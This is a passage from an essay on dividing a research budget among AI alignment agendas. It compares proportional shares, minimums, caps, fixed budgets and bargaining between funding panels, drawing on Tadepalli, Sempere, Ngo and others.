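Karthik Tadepalli's *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* makes a more practical argument by simulating a risk-averse donor who divides money among causes of uncertain value. It compares simple rules with the split that maximises the donor's expected utility. Giving everything to the cause with the highest expected value was right most often, but furthest off when wrong. Dividing the money in proportion to the donor's best guesses was rarely the best choice but was never very wrong.

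A commenter objected that this relies on a doubtful kind of risk aversion. Suppose a donor can either flip a fair coin to decide which of two people to help, or take a 60 percent chance of helping both. A sufficiently risk-averse donor will flip the coin, although each person would prefer a 60 percent chance of help to a 50 percent one. Tadepalli replied that risk neutrality also has unacceptable consequences, such as placing infinite value on some lotteries, but didn't try to persuade anyone who was less averse to risk.

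If returns are logarithmic, even a risk-neutral funder can justify proportional shares. This justification requires returns to be at least roughly logarithmic, which is uncertain for a field as young as alignment.

### Minimum shares and caps

Many funders might prefer a looser rule, such as giving every agenda at least 10 percent or no agenda more than 40 percent. No rule in the table produces exactly this kind of limit. If a funder trusts both its rule and its estimates, a limit either changes nothing or makes the result worse.

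Limits make more sense as corrections to estimates. With logarithmic returns, a 20 percent minimum for C changes the split among A, B and C from 50/33/17 to 48/32/20. The funder would have chosen the same split without a minimum if its best guess for C were 0.125 instead of 0.10. A 40 percent cap on A changes the original split to 40/40/20, which the funder would have chosen without a cap if its best guess for A were 0.20 instead of 0.30.

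Noguer i Alonso cites a similar finding by Jagannathan and Ma (2003) about investments. When investors minimise variance, forbidding negative holdings has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated covariances. The restriction can therefore improve results even when it would be a mistake for an investor with perfect information.

An overconfident funder gains the most from a minimum share. Suppose its credences lead it to split the budget 90/5/5, and a 10 percent minimum changes the split to 80/10/10. If the credences are right, the minimum costs the equivalent of about 4 percent of the budget. If 50/33/17 is right instead, the minimum reduces the loss from 42 to 22 percent. The minimum is therefore worth having if the chance that 50/33/17 is right is more than about 11 percent.

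A funder who recognised that it might be overconfident could include that chance in its credences, and would then choose a less extreme split even without minimums. Minimums are for funders who are overconfident without knowing it, so they have to set them before they become enthusiastic about one agenda.

Minimums also keep some research going on agendas that the rule would drop, such as C under the ambiguity-averse rule at T = 50. A pilot study in the earlier example cost the equivalent of $5 million, so a minimum of about 5 percent might be enough to fund one. If C needed $40 million to achieve anything, a 5 percent minimum would be useful only if it could pay for a test of the idea.

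The counting problem returns when the list is long. With 70 agendas, a minimum of 1 percent each would use up 70 percent of the budget before the funder had compared any of them. Setting a minimum for each family of agendas instead would leave more money free.

A funder can check how much good a limit prevents. Noguer i Alonso proves that a portfolio is the best one its limits allow only if, after adjusting for risk, those limits explain all the remaining differences in marginal value. With a 48/32/20 split, the last dollar does as much good in A as in B, but 20 percent less in C. If that gap grows, the funder should either lower the minimum or be able to explain why it distrusts its estimate for C.

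### Trades that fixed shares prevent

Shares that were right when the funder set them can do harm if they stay the same every year. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considered a funder who gives each cause a fixed amount every year. The grants the funder accepts and rejects imply how much it values one cause compared with another. In Sempere's example, one year's decisions imply that a unit of good in the first cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the second. The next year, one cause has better opportunities and the other has worse ones, but the budgets don't change, so the funder's decisions imply a different value.

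This inconsistency wastes money. Suppose that another $1 million would buy three useful results in A or one in C in the first year, and one in A or three in C in the second. If the funder moves $1 million from C to A in the first year and $1 million from A to C in the second, both agendas end up with two more results than they would have had. Because both agendas gain, the funder doesn't have to decide how much a result in A is worth compared with one in C.

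Richard Ngo replied under Sempere's post that the problem comes from annual budgets and would arise even with a single worldview. Each worldview could solve it by saving money or borrowing from its own future budget. In the example, A spends $1 million of its second-year money early, C saves $1 million for the second year, and both gain two results without trading. Sempere called this a good point, but still wanted a funder's values to be consistent across causes. Some attractive trades would also require more money than a cause could borrow from its own future budget.

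Michael St. Jules preferred giving each moral theory a representative, with a budget proportional to the funder's credence in that theory. The representatives can lend to each other and trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues also propose bargaining to repair proportional shares. In one of their cases, a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that opposes them. If she divides her money between fertility treatment and contraception, the two gifts cancel out. Malaria nets do some good according to both theories, so representatives who could bargain would agree to spend everything on nets.

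An alignment funder with two panels could see something similar. Suppose each panel has $50 million. One gives A a 0.30 chance of working, B 0.20 and C none, and the other gives C 0.30, B 0.20 and A none. If each backs its favourite, each expects 15 million units of benefit from the whole $100 million. If they agree to spend it all on B, each expects 20 million. With constant returns, this compromise is worthwhile whenever both panels think B is more than half as good as their favourite.

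Bargaining can therefore lead panels with equal budgets to put all the money into B, so only each panel's influence stays fixed. But the funder could also have averaged the panels' estimates, which gives A and C a 0.15 chance each and B a 0.20 chance, and then backed B without negotiation. Bargaining is more useful when the panels disagree about values, because their estimates then have no common scale on which to average them.

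Agreements that depend on the future are harder to keep. A panel that expects superintelligence soon might borrow from a more sceptical panel and promise to repay the money if superintelligence hasn't arrived in five years. By then, the funder may have lost confidence in the borrower and cut its budget, or the borrower may decide that a new emergency matters more than its debt. A single funder can enforce repayment between its own panels, but separate funders would have to trust each other.

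Sempere also objects that negotiated values depend on how skilful or stubborn each side is. Sempere would rather invest in better estimates of how different causes compare, but acknowledges that these estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

### Costs, stability and persuasive advocates

Some of the best reasons for fixed shares don't depend on the returns to research. The most obvious is the cost of comparing agendas, and the calculation above gives an upper limit on what a comparison is worth. If 50/33/17 is the right split and returns are logarithmic, a funder who would otherwise divide $100 million equally should pay at most about $8.4 million to learn the right split. For a funder with $1 billion, the limit is about $84 million.

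In a footnote to his original post, Sempere guesses that Open Philanthropy could develop better estimates for less than $10 million. That would be a bargain for a funder with $1 billion a year, if the estimates were reliable. But reliable estimates for alignment agendas may be impossible to get at any price right now, which is a better argument for fixed shares than the cost of staff time.

Fixed shares also make funding more predictable. Tadepalli, replying to Sempere, thought it would be very hard to run animal welfare organisations if funding for the area went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million. If returns are logarithmic each year, those three years would achieve as much as a steady $84 million a year, although they average $140 million. Large swings are worthwhile only when opportunities also change a lot. A funder can often provide the same stability through multi-year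 grants, which protect the organisations it already supports without fixing their agenda's share. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years instead of constantly.

Fixed shares can also protect a funder from persuasive but mistaken arguments. Ngo imagined advocates of a worldview focused on AI risk who become more alarmed every year. They keep borrowing from the budget of a worldview focused on farm animals and promise to repay the money once they are less alarmed. Ngo argued that separate budgets are meant to protect the farm-animal worldview in case the AI-risk worldview is completely wrong. Chappell similarly defends proportional shares because they give only a small part of the money to a worldview that never deserved any.

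Suppose C's advocates persuade the funder that C's chance of working is 0.35 instead of 0.10. With constant returns, a funder who maximises expected value moves the whole budget to C. A funder who uses proportional shares raises C's share from 17 to 41 percent, and one who uses fixed shares changes nothing.

Under logarithmic returns, however, keeping the 50/33/17 shares is equivalent to losing 15 percent of the budget if the advocates are right, while changing to the new proportional shares is equivalent to losing 13 percent if they are wrong. Successes are also more likely overall if the advocates are right, so losing a given share of the budget matters more in that case. Between those two choices, keeping the old shares is better only if advocates who make such a persuasive case are wrong more than about 63 percent of the time. Ngo suggests that supporters of the alarmed worldview make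 concrete predictions about what would leave them more or less alarmed before they borrow any money. Those predictions would help a funder find out how often such advocates are wrong.
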